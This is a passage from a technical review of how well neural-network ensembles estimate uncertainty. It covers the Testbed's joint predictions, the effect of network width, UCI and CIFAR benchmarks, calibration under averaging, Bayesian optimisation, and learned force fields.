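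The same applies to ensembles. The earlier two-member ensembles all gave the first class an average probability of 0.5. Suppose each is now applied to two nearly identical images. The ensemble's probability that both images belong to the first class is 0.25 if both members assign that class 0.5, 0.41 if they assign it 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.50 if they assign it 0.999 and 0.001. A joint score therefore depends on how much the members disagree, unlike the score for a single image.

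On single inputs, a well-tuned ensemble had a loss of 0.128 and a single network had 0.129. Their joint losses on ten inputs were 1.356 and 1.367. A single network treats the ten outcomes as independent, and the disagreement among the ensemble's members barely improved on that. Langevin sampling, which needed far more computation, reached 0.947. Adding a fixed random network to each ensemble member and allowing the training data to be reweighted lowered the ensemble's joint loss to 1.015, but didn't improve its predictions for single inputs.

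Plots of individual members suggest why. The ordinary ensemble's members learned nearly the same boundary between the classes, while those with added random networks learned clearly different ones. By this standard, the ordinary deep ensemble was too certain. Having too few members doesn't explain the result, because Osband and colleagues tried up to 100 and saw no clear gain beyond ten. The weight penalty may be partly responsible, although they tuned its strength.

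Osband and colleagues also gave the improved ensemble an unusual advantage by drawing its added networks from the same process that generated the data, which a user with real data cannot do. The gain therefore shows that the ordinary ensemble lacked useful disagreement, but not how much of it a user could restore in practice. The gain was largest with few training points, and 100 points is already plenty when there are only two inputs.

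Osband and colleagues changed the generating networks' activation function and varied the width of their hidden layers from 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores stayed highly correlated across most of these versions, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of random network. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also reports, over ten random seeds, that most methods were statistically indistinguishable from a single network on single inputs but differed clearly on joint predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ensembles needed the added random networks to do well with little data. Much the same team wrote that paper and the Testbed, so it is not an independent replication.

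Unlike the Testbed's ensembles, the 50-member ensemble of Izmailov and colleagues clearly beat a single network when predictions were scored one image at a time. Osband and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because they tuned every method directly on the Testbed's losses and because their trained networks had the same design as the ones that generated the data. Both would help a single network and leave less for an ensemble to correct.

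### Averages of ensembles

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) grouped networks into several smaller ensembles, averaged the predictions within each, and measured how the disagreement between these averages changed with ensemble size. In one experiment, he trained networks with 64 hidden units on four noisy points from a sine curve and compared ten ensembles of equal size. As each ensemble grew from 1 to 64 networks, the ensembles disagreed less, including in the gaps between training points.

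Averaging has this effect on any independent random quantities. If the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of σ at some input, the averages of M networks have a standard deviation of σ/√M, which is σ/8 for ensembles of 64 networks. Kirsch found the same pattern in groups of random forests, which contain no neural networks.

The disagreement between ensemble averages measures how much the average prediction would change if someone trained a new ensemble, not how far that prediction might be from the truth. The total disagreement among all the networks is the disagreement between ensembles plus the average disagreement within them, so a spread computed from the individual networks includes both. The bounds become far too narrow only if one averages each ensemble first and then treats the averages as members.

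Kirsch repeated the exercise with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. He grouped them in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less with one another and were somewhat worse at separating familiar images from pictures of house numbers. Disagreement fell partly because there were fewer groups to compare. If the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of groups, averaging within groups of 12 would alone reduce it by a factor of 12, and having only two groups instead of 24 raises that factor to 23.

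### Does a wide network contain an ensemble?

Kirsch also suggests, more speculatively, that a wide network may act as a hidden ensemble whose parts average out their differences, because a wide layer adds up the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less as they grew wider.

To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST handwritten digits. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and he multiplied both widths by up to 128. Accuracy stayed between 98% and 98.7%. The table shows the members' disagreement, measured by mutual information, for ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. The last column is the chance that a picture of clothing causes more disagreement than a digit.

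| Width | Digits | Ambiguous digits | Clothing | Clothing ranked above digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| × 8 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| × 32 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| × 128 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement about clothing fell by half between the narrowest and widest networks, while disagreement about digits fell by three quarters. The ratio between them doubled, from 5.7 to 11.5, and the ensemble became slightly better at telling the two apart. Most of the change looks like an error of scale, and the ranking of inputs by uncertainty did not get worse. A fixed disagreement threshold that detects unfamiliar images with narrow networks may therefore be too high for wide ones.

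The pattern fits the averaging explanation poorly. If the number of independent parts in a network grew in proportion to its width, making the network 128 times wider should reduce the variance between networks about 128-fold. Mutual information should fall by a similar factor, since it behaves roughly like a variance when disagreement is small. But mutual information only halved for clothing, and it stopped falling once the networks were 32 times their original width. Some hidden averaging is still possible, because averaging reduces variance less when the parts make similar errors.

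A levelling off is closer to what the wide-network formula predicts, because the disagreement from the random starting functions remains at any width. Kirsch writes that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, citing Lee and colleagues among others. But the formula from Lee and colleagues implies this only if the starting functions are zero or otherwise leave no variance after training. The formula is also only an analogy here, because it applies to squared error and Kirsch trained classifiers with dropout.

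Kirsch also tried to recover the supposed hidden ensemble from one network at 64 times the original width. He searched for ten sets of its units that each fitted the training data and overlapped as little as possible. These ten smaller networks disagreed about as much as ten separately trained wide networks. But the search rewarded differences between them, so their disagreement shows that a wide network contains several usable smaller ones, but not that it averages their predictions. The full network was also better at recognising unfamiliar images than the ten extracted from it. Kirsch says his results do not prove that hidden averaging causes the decline.

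He also reports that Fellaji and Pennerath had independently seen model uncertainty decline in simple networks as they varied network and data set size. In their experiments, wider networks became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images when trained on CIFAR-10, but not when trained on MNIST. The slight improvement in Kirsch's table may therefore not carry over to harder images.

More data should usually reduce model uncertainty, so a decline is not a fault in itself. It is less obvious how uncertainty should change with network size. A wider network can represent more functions, but its exact posterior also changes with width and approaches that of a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty need not be zero. Kirsch's experiment shows that an ensemble's disagreement depends on width, a design choice that has nothing to do with the data. It does not show at which width the disagreement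 is too low, because Kirsch did not compute the exact posterior at each width.

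## Results on standard data sets

Real data sets have many test outcomes but no known true function, so a score can only compare a forecast with a noisy outcome. When noise makes up most of the error, an ensemble with badly shaped bounds can still score well.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prediction has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 relative to the true function. The correct total variance is then 1.09, which gives an expected NLL of 0.543 without the constant. Ignoring model uncertainty and stating a variance of 1 gives 0.545, while doubling the model's standard deviation everywhere, from 0.3 to 0.6, gives 0.554. Without noise, the same doubling would raise the NLL by 0.32, and ignoring model uncertainty would make it infinite.

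### Small networks on the UCI data

The usual regression benchmark consists of ten data sets from the UCI repository, a public archive. The smallest has 308 measurements of yacht hulls, and the largest has 515,345 songs whose release year the network has to predict. The standard protocol is to test on a random tenth of the data, usually repeated over 20 splits. Each test set therefore has about 31 points for the yacht data and 51 for the Boston house prices.

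Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their original deep ensembles on these sets with five small networks, mostly with one hidden layer of 50 units. The ensembles had a lower NLL than published results for Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the ten sets but a larger typical error on eight of the ten. Their lower NLL therefore came from better estimates of total uncertainty. The table gives the NLL from the same experiments for networks trained on squared error, where the spread is the only source of width, and for networks that also estimate the noise. Comparing the two shows which part of the uncertainty mattered.

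| Data set | Five networks, spread only | Ten networks, spread only | One network with noise estimate | Five networks with noise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Naval | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

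Except on the naval data, a single network with a noise estimate did far better than ten networks without one. Adding four more networks with noise estimates lowered the NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.23. On the power-plant data, nearly all of the good score came from the noise estimate, which does not depend on disagreement between members. The naval data are the exception, probably because they contain very little noise (the typical error there rounds to 0.00).

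The improvement from five to ten networks in the spread-only columns is mostly a sampling effect. Five networks sometimes agree closely by chance, which inflates the part of the NLL that divides the squared error by the squared spread. If the predictions were independent Gaussian draws, going from five networks to ten would reduce that part by 43% on average. On the Boston, concrete, power and protein data, the whole NLL fell by 37% to 44%.

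Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also measured coverage on the song data. The 80% intervals built from the spread of five networks contained only 20% of the test outcomes, while intervals that included the learned noise were well calibrated. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the spread must have been about a fifth of the typical error, so it accounted for about 4% of the squared error. The spread is far too small as an estimate of total uncertainty, but it might be about right for model uncertainty, because with half a million songs most of the remaining error could well be noise. Nobody can check this from the data, because the true function is unknown.

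### The comparison with NOMU

Heiss and colleagues tested NOMU on nine of the ten sets and compared its scores with the published scores for deep ensembles. Deep ensembles had the lower NLL on four sets, NOMU had the lower NLL on three, and they tied on two. The largest differences were on the energy data, where NOMU scored 0.77 and deep ensembles 1.38, and on the Boston data, where NOMU scored 2.68 and deep ensembles 2.41. The comparison did not include hyper-deep ensembles.

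NOMU has no separate output for data noise, so its single uncertainty output had to cover both data noise and model uncertainty, with c set on validation data. It still performed about as well as a method that estimates the noise directly. The two methods' model-uncertainty bounds looked very different on the toy curves, so a benchmark on which they score about the same is a poor test of the shape of those bounds.

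The reprinted comparison also makes the deep-ensemble averages look less certain than they probably were. For the Boston data, the original table gives ±0.25 for the NLL of both deep ensembles and dropout, but Heiss and colleagues give 95% intervals of ±0.49 for deep ensembles and ±0.11 for dropout. The wider interval is correct if 0.25 is a standard error, and the narrower one is correct if it is a standard deviation over the 20 splits. A standard deviation is more plausible, because the original table also gives the ensembles' typical Boston error as 3.28 ± 1.00. If 1.00 were a standard error, the errors on single splits would have a standard deviation of 4.5, which is larger than their mean. With the narrower interval, deep ensembles clearly beat NOMU on the Boston data.

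### Searching over architectures as well

In *AutoDEUQ*, Egele, Lusch and colleagues (2021) extended the variation among ensemble members to network design. They varied the number of units, the activation functions and the connections between layers, along with training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They chose designs by evolutionary search and settings with a statistical model of earlier results. After training 500 networks, they selected up to five by validation NLL, using the same greedy rule as hyper-deep ensembles.

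They also adapted the method of Wenzel and colleagues to regression and ran it on the same data. This is one of the few tests of hyperparameter ensembles in regression not run by Heiss and colleagues. The deep-ensemble column repeats the original results.

| Data set | Data points | Deep ensemble | Hyperparameter ensemble | AutoDEUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 1.18 | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Boston | 506 | 2.41 | 2.15 | 2.46 |
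| Energy | 768 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.06 | 4.09 | 2.86 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.94 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 8,192 | −1.20 | 6.89 | −1.40 |
| Power | 9,568 | 2.79 | 5.24 | 2.66 |
| Naval | 11,934 | −5.63 | −3.03 | −8.24 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.83 | 21.12 | 2.48 |
| Songs | 515,345 | 3.35 | 7.44 | 3.22 |

The hyperparameter ensemble beat the deep ensemble on the three smallest sets and lost on the other seven, sometimes by a wide margin. If a shortage of validation data were the only weakness of such ensembles in regression, they should do worse on the smallest sets and better on the larger ones. On the protein data, the hyperparameter ensemble's typical error was 5.09, not much above the deep ensemble's 4.71, but its NLL was 21. A forecast of constant width with errors of that size would need a standard deviation of about 0.8, six times too small, to reach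 that NLL.

Egele and colleagues attribute the bad scores to the plain network design they took from Wenzel and colleagues. That seems a weak explanation, because the deep ensembles in the comparison used an even simpler network. The scores resemble those of ensembles that rely on the spread and leave out the noise, but Egele and colleagues don't describe their adaptation in enough detail to tell whether that happened. They were also promoting a rival method, so these scores are little more than a reason to doubt that hyperparameter ensembles work in regression without careful adaptation.

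AutoDEUQ had the best NLL on eight of the ten sets, but most of its gains seem to be gains in accuracy. If a method shrinks its errors and the width of its forecasts by the same factor, the NLL falls by the logarithm of that factor. On the protein data, the typical error fell from 4.71 to 3.52, which would lower the NLL by 0.29, and the actual drop was 0.35. On the yacht data, the expected drop was 1.28 and the actual drop was 1.35. On the energy data, the fall in error would lower the NLL by 1.68, but it dropped by only 0.77. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that varying the architecture improved the uncertainty relative to the errors. The comparison is also between networks chosen by a modern search and small, fixed networks from years earlier.

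A toy problem in the same paper shows model uncertainty more clearly. Egele and colleagues drew 200 noisy points from a sine curve on each side of a gap that spans more than six full waves, and selected five networks from each of several pools of 500. The ensemble was too certain in the gap when the networks in the pool differed only in their starting weights, only in their settings or only in their architecture, but its uncertainty band widened there when both settings and architecture varied.

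However, more variety wasn't always better. One search method produced the most varied architectures, but Egele and colleagues judged its uncertainty to be far too high in the gap and beyond the data. Plain random search, which is also the first step of a hyper-deep ensemble, produced the least varied ensemble because few of the many different networks it found were good enough for the greedy rule to select. The researchers judged these results by eye from single plots, and the selection rule uses no data from the gap, so the good result may partly be luck.

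### Hyper-deep ensembles on photographs

The evidence for hyper-deep ensembles comes from image classification. Wenzel and colleagues compared four-member deep and hyper-deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10,000 test images each, using a 20-layer network, ResNet-20, and a much larger one, Wide ResNet-28-10. The hyperparameter search varied six weight penalties, one for each block of the network, and the strength of label smoothing, which trains the network to assign a little probability to the wrong classes. The deep ensemble used the single best setting from the same search.

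| Network and data | Measure | Single network | Deep ensemble | Hyper-deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | NLL | 1.178 | 0.971 | 0.925 |
| | Accuracy | 68.2% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| | Accuracy | 92.7% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| | Calibration error | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | NLL | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.652 |

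On CIFAR-100 with the smaller network, the hyper-deep ensemble classified about 160 more images correctly than the deep ensemble, and its members disagreed more. Its NLL was 0.046 lower, so it typically gave the true class about 5% more probability. With the larger network, its NLL was only 0.009 lower, or about 1% more probability. Going from one network to a deep ensemble typically raised the true class's probability by 23% with the smaller network and 16% with the larger one, so in both cases most of the benefit came from using an ensemble at all.

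Hyper-deep ensembles did not reliably improve calibration. In tests with smaller networks on CIFAR-100 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Wenzel and colleagues found very strong statistical evidence that hyper-deep ensembles improved NLL and accuracy. They found no evidence of an improvement in calibration error, with p-values of 0.25 for three members and 0.33 for five. For large ensembles of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, the hyper-deep version was slightly less well calibrated than the deep one.

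One reason these data suit the method is the amount of validation data, which was 10,000 images for the smaller networks on CIFAR-100. If two networks have true accuracies of 72% and 73% and make independent errors, the better one will score higher on 10,000 validation images about 94% of the time, but on 200 images only 59% of the time. With 10,000 images, the selection rule can therefore reject bad settings and detect small differences between good ones, which two validation points from a toy curve do not allow.

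The other feature is that nobody knows the best penalty beforehand. Photographs contain a lot of detail unrelated to the class, and a large network can memorise its training set, so some regularisation helps. Several combinations of six penalties may work about equally well but lead to different errors. When networks trained with these combinations disagree, the differences are between reasonable answers, which was often not the case on the exact toy curves.

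### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Researchers often test how classifiers handle images unlike their training data by adding synthetic corruptions, such as blur or fog, at increasing strength. Heiss and colleagues cite several comparisons, including a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, as showing that deep ensembles consistently do better than other ensemble methods. Wenzel and colleagues applied over 30 types of corruption to CIFAR-10. All their ensembles improved on a single network, but the ensemble methods had similar mean accuracies, so the extra variety of a hyper-deep ensemble brought no clear gain in accuracy on these images.

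The trained ensembles also classified images from other collections, where any confident answer is either wrong or right only by chance. The table gives the average probability the ensemble assigns to its top class, which should be low, and the chance that one of these images gets a lower confidence than an image from the original data set, which should be high.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Confidence, deep | Confidence, hyper-deep | Ranking, deep | Ranking, hyper-deep |
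|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.502 | 0.524 | 0.816 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.538 | 0.580 | 0.796 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.599 | 0.608 | 0.972 | 0.967 |

In three of the four cases, the hyper-deep ensemble was more confident than the deep ensemble about images it had no basis for classifying. It was slightly better at telling the other CIFAR collection's photographs apart from familiar images, but slightly worse with the house numbers, which look less like the training photographs. When the ensembles were trained on CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept 23.7% of the house numbers for the hyper-deep ensemble and 18.5% for the deep ensemble.

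These differences are mostly small, and the table has only four rows. But they are what one would expect from a selection rule that uses only familiar images.

### Why averaging can make forecasts too wide

So far the risk has mostly been overconfidence. Combined forecasts can also be underconfident, because the average of several well-calibrated forecasts generally is.

Averaging two perfectly calibrated classifiers can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each classifier gives its preferred class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. If the classifiers use different features and make independent errors, they agree on 68% of images. The ensemble's confidence on these images is 0.8, but its accuracy is 94%. On the other 32%, the classifiers disagree and the average is 0.5, which is correct because both classes are equally likely.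 The ensemble's expected calibration error is therefore 0.096, although each member's is zero.

This happens whenever calibrated members disagree. Let y be 1 if a given class occurs and 0 if not, and let p_m be member m's probability for it. Calibration implies that the average of y · p_m over all images equals the average of p_m². Averaging over the members as well, we get

E[y · p̄] = (1/M) Σ E[p_m²]

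where p̄ is the ensemble's probability. If p̄ were calibrated too, the left side would have to equal E[p̄²]. But the right side exceeds E[p̄²] by exactly the average variance of the members' probabilities. The more they disagree, the further the average is from being calibrated.

The same thing can happen in regression. If the noise variance is 1 and each of two members has an independent error with variance 0.44, a calibrated member predicts a variance of 1.44. Averaging the two predictions halves the members' error variance, so the average has an error variance of 1.22, including noise. The mixture formula for a deep ensemble instead gives 1.44 plus an expected 0.22 for the disagreement between members, a total of 1.66. A nominal 95% interval with this variance would contain about 97.8% of outcomes.

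One alternative is to average the members' quantiles instead of their densities. For Gaussian members with equal variances, this gives a Gaussian forecast with the same variance as each member, centred on their average prediction. In the example, coverage of the 95% interval falls to 96.7%, which is closer to the target. But this forecast is narrower because it leaves out the disagreement between the members' means, which reflects model uncertainty. If the data were noise-free and the members fit their points exactly, each member's predicted variance would be near zero. The width of the combined forecast would then also be near zero, even in a large gap in the data where the members' predictions differ wildly.

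Ensemble members are often overconfident, and averaging their predictions corrects this. In tests by Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-100, single Wide ResNets had a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.019 for hyper-deep ensembles of four. When the members are better calibrated or more varied, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident. This may be why the large hyper-deep ensembles lost a little calibration, and why the deep ensemble of Izmailov and colleagues was slightly underconfident on ordinary images. Recalibrating the finished ensemble can correct such an overall error, but even when the total forecasts are too wide on average, the spread among members can still be too narrow in a gap in the training data.

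### Does the disagreement add anything?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles are cautious about unfamiliar images because their members disagree more about them, and found little support for this explanation.

They measured a classifier's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. The ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. For example, if two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each member has an uncertainty of 0.18, and their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5, of which 0.32 comes from their disagreement.

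Abe and colleagues measured the disagreement between members and the uncertainty of single networks for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. They compared the original test images with new ones of the same classes, some from other sources and some with synthetic corruptions. As expected, members disagreed more about the new images, but single networks were also less certain about them. When single networks were equally uncertain about original and new images, members disagreed about them by nearly the same amount. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

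This matters for anyone who interprets the two parts as data noise and model uncertainty. A correct measure of model uncertainty should be higher on unfamiliar images even when the apparent noise is the same. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference behaves this way, but the ensembles did not. They advised caution in using ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, for instance when choosing which data to collect next.

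A second test compared ensembles with larger single networks. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome: about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. For comparison, Abe and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with matched performance, and found correlations about as high.

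The ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, so their disagreement measures how much averaging helps. It also predicts the benefit of a larger network if the larger network helps on the same images. Dern and colleagues' theorem about random-feature models gives one reason why it might.

In a third experiment, Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles hold up better under shifted data than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. Using 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, they plotted each network's error on shifted images against its error on ordinary ones. The single networks lay close to a line, and the ensembles lay on nearly the same line. The result also held for NLL, the Brier score and a measure of calibration. Ensembles that mixed different architectures and training procedures gave no extra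 robustness either. These mixed ensembles are the closest in the study to hyper-deep ensembles, but they were random groups of similarly accurate networks, whereas hyper-deep ensembles are selected greedily.

These findings provide little evidence about inputs far outside the training data, because the shifted images still belonged to the classes the networks had learned. Abe and colleagues also scored predictions one image at a time, so their tests could not detect an advantage in joint predictions, although Osband and colleagues found hardly any such advantage for ordinary deep ensembles.

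Abe and colleagues consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network and do not advise against using them. They note that it isn't always easy to train a single network that performs as well.

The main control in these studies, a single larger network, also has no counterpart in noise-free regression. A classifier's class probabilities already express some uncertainty, so one can measure what disagreement between ensemble members adds. A network trained with squared error to predict a single number gives no uncertainty estimate, and even a network with a noise output should predict almost no noise when the data are exact. All or nearly all of the band's width therefore comes from the spread between members, which a single larger network cannot provide.

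## What happens when the bounds steer decisions

In the tests so far, the experimenter chose the points at which to score the bounds. When the experimenter uses an ensemble to choose where to measure next, the choice depends on the bounds. An error in the bounds at one input in a hundred may hardly change an average score, but if it makes that input look like the best option, the experimenter will measure there next.

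### Choosing among three candidates

Suppose we want the highest value of a noise-free function and have three candidates. We have measured A at 1.0. The ensemble predicts 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C. The true values are 0.95 for B and 1.1 for C. A common rule picks the candidate with the highest upper bound, f̂(x) + c · σ̂(x), so a candidate can win through a high prediction or high uncertainty. The table applies this rule with c = 2.

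| Bounds | Spread at A, B, C | Upper bounds at A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | C |
| Too wide at A | 0.15, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 | A again |
| Too narrow at C | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 | B, then A again |

With sensible bounds, the rule picks C and finds the best value. If the members disagree at A, the rule measures A again, which gives no new information because the measurements are exact. If the members agree too closely at C, the rule first tries B, gets 0.95, and then prefers A to both B and C. Bounds that are too narrow at an untried point can therefore also cause repeated queries and leave the best candidate untried.

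A larger c would correct the choice in both cases. When the bounds are too wide at A, C overtakes A once c exceeds 2.7. When the bounds are too narrow at C, C overtakes A after B is measured, once c exceeds 4. But no value of c would lead to C if the spread at C were zero, or if the spread at A were at least as large as the spread at C.

The decision rule can also fail when the uncertainty estimates are right, if it gives them too little weight. With the sensible spreads and c = 0.5, the upper bounds are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.75, so the rule picks A.

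### Optimisation with 72 measurements

Bayesian optimisation repeats this choice many times, adding each new measurement to the training data. Heiss and colleagues tested it without noise on four standard functions and on functions drawn from random networks, with 5, 10 and 20 inputs. Each run began with eight random points, and each method then chose 64 more, one at a time, always taking the point with the highest upper bound. The final regret is the gap between the function's maximum and the best value found, as a fraction of the maximum. The table gives the average final regret over the five kinds of function.

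| Method | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMU | 0.0287 | 0.0840 | 0.112 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0518 | 0.115 | 0.171 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 0.0713 | 0.0932 | 0.137 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0470 | 0.0696 | 0.139 |
| Gaussian process, same calibration | 0.0503 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Gaussian process, its own calibration | 0.0414 | 0.0946 | 0.117 |
| Random search | 0.193 | 0.235 | 0.280 |

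With five inputs, deep ensembles had lower regret than hyper-deep ensembles, although the 95% intervals overlap. (A more detailed table in the same paper gives 0.0759 for hyper-deep ensembles, which doesn't change the order.) With 10 and 20 inputs, hyper-deep ensembles had lower regret. The intervals barely separate at 10 inputs but are clearly apart at 20.

This seems at odds with the regression results. On random functions with 10 inputs, the average NLL was 6.44 for hyper-deep ensembles and 0.10 for deep ensembles. With 20 inputs, the averages were 3.58 and 0.30 respectively. But Heiss and colleagues note that in so many dimensions, this score hardly tests the bounds close to known points. Those bounds are particularly important to an optimiser, which can get stuck at a local optimum if uncertainty near known points is not low.

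Much of the contradiction disappears when the results are separated by function. On the random functions, where the experiments measured both regression and optimisation, deep ensembles had better bounds than hyper-deep ensembles and also ranked ahead of them in optimisation, with 5, 10 and 20 inputs. The hyper-deep advantage in the averages comes largely from two standard functions, Levy and Rosenbrock. On Rosenbrock with 20 inputs, the regret was 0.003 for hyper-deep ensembles and 0.065 for deep ensembles. On Levy with 20 inputs, deep ensembles ranked below random search.

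It is unclear why hyper-deep ensembles did so well on Levy and Rosenbrock. Regret depends on the ensemble's average prediction as well as its spread, and both functions have an overall slope towards their optimum. Strongly regularised members may fit that slope better because they smooth over small bumps. If so, the advantage came mainly from the average prediction rather than the bounds.

### A rule that prevents repeats

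Heiss and colleagues added a safeguard against repeated queries. If the point with the highest upper bound lies too close to a point already measured, the program doubles c and searches again, up to 15 times. If the point is still too close after that, the program measures it anyway. The minimum distance starts at 1/16 and shrinks to 0.01 by the end of the run, so that late queries can refine a good solution.

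In the three-candidate example, this safeguard hides both faults. When the bounds are too wide at A, one doubling raises the upper bounds to 1.6, 1.3 and 1.8, and the program picks C. When they are too narrow at C, the program measures B first, and then two doublings raise C's upper bound to 1.4, above A's 1.0. A method that would otherwise have returned to A forever therefore finds the best candidate with at most one extra measurement.

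The program also needed a starting value for c. For each method, Heiss and colleagues tried one value that made the bounds 0.05 wide on average after the first eight points and another that made them 0.5 wide, then reported whichever gave the lower average regret. They note that exploration at the narrow setting comes mainly from the doubling safeguard. Deep ensembles did better at that setting with 5, 10 and 20 inputs, so much of the exploration in the runs that gave their best results came from this safeguard. Hyper-deep ensembles beat deep ensembles at both settings with 10 and 20 inputs, so the choice of starting width does not explain the reversal.

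With 10 inputs, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest regret of all the methods, even though its tube-shaped bounds do not close at the data. This also suggests that regret is a poor measure of the bounds at known points. Neither kind of ensemble was run without the safeguard, so it is unknown how many of the 64 queries would otherwise have been repeats. The Gaussian process with its own calibration had no safeguard and had lower average regret than the version with the safeguard at all three numbers of inputs. But it also re-estimated its scale at every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the doubling.

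The safeguard still allows near-repeats. With 20 inputs, it permits a query 0.07 from an earlier one, which usually adds very little information. Doubling c also sends the search to wherever the spread is largest, which helps only if the spread is large in unexplored regions. In plots with two inputs, the hyper-deep ensemble's spread was very low across most of the space and inexplicably high in a few small patches.

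### Other evidence from Bayesian optimisation

Deep ensembles also did relatively poorly in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023). On some benchmarks, the best value they found levelled off below what other Bayesian neural networks reached. The study found that training on fewer points could make the ensemble's uncertainty smaller, which cannot happen in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. This error is particularly harmful in optimisation, because the search starts with very few points, when exploration is most needed.

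*Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) used deep ensembles in a different role, to predict which designs were feasible. Over ten random seeds, the ensembles matched Gaussian processes on simple problems and beat them in higher dimensions. The Gaussian processes did well only when they could closely approximate the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs, so the ensembles' advantage may have come mostly from accuracy.

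Evidence is mixed on whether better-calibrated bounds lead to better choices. In *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and Jordahn (2023) found that models with higher calibration error tended to have higher regret, but the association disappeared when they controlled for the type of model. Recalibrating the models generally did not reduce regret. They also argue that calibration itself is difficult with the small samples typical of Bayesian optimisation. In *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), however, recalibrating a Gaussian process after each new measurement led to better optima, averaged over five runs.

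Under the upper-bound rule, recalibration can help or hurt the search. If recalibration multiplies every spread by the same factor, it has the same effect as changing c. The search explores more or less, but the order of the candidates by uncertainty stays the same. Whether more exploration helps depends on how many measurements remain and whether a better region exists, which calibration doesn't measure.

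### Force fields and unfamiliar structures

Researchers in molecular simulation use ensembles for a simpler decision, whether to trust a prediction at all. A learned force field predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Its training data usually come from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate but slow. If the force fields in an ensemble give different predictions for a structure, the user can run the slow calculation and add the result to the training data. This method works only if the predictions differ on the structures where they are wrong.

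*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of ensemble on carbon, including a deep ensemble, with 100 members in each. On held-out structures similar to the training data, the deep ensemble's typical energy error was about 0.006 electronvolts per atom. Its average spread was similar in size to its average error, but spread and error were only weakly correlated across structures.

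They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals until the atoms' surroundings no longer resembled the training data. For diamond, most of the reference energies fell more than one standard deviation from the prediction, compared with the roughly one third expected from a correct Gaussian estimate. As the crystals moved away from the training data, the ensemble's spread rose a little, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened in all four kinds of ensemble. The ensembles had 100 members, so the chance agreement that affects ensembles of five cannot explain it.

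A calibration factor would not correct this, because it rescales the bounds without changing their shape. Any threshold low enough to flag the most distorted crystals would also flag milder distortions with smaller errors. A simulation that drifts gradually toward an extreme structure might still trigger a warning on the way, but one that jumps straight there might not.

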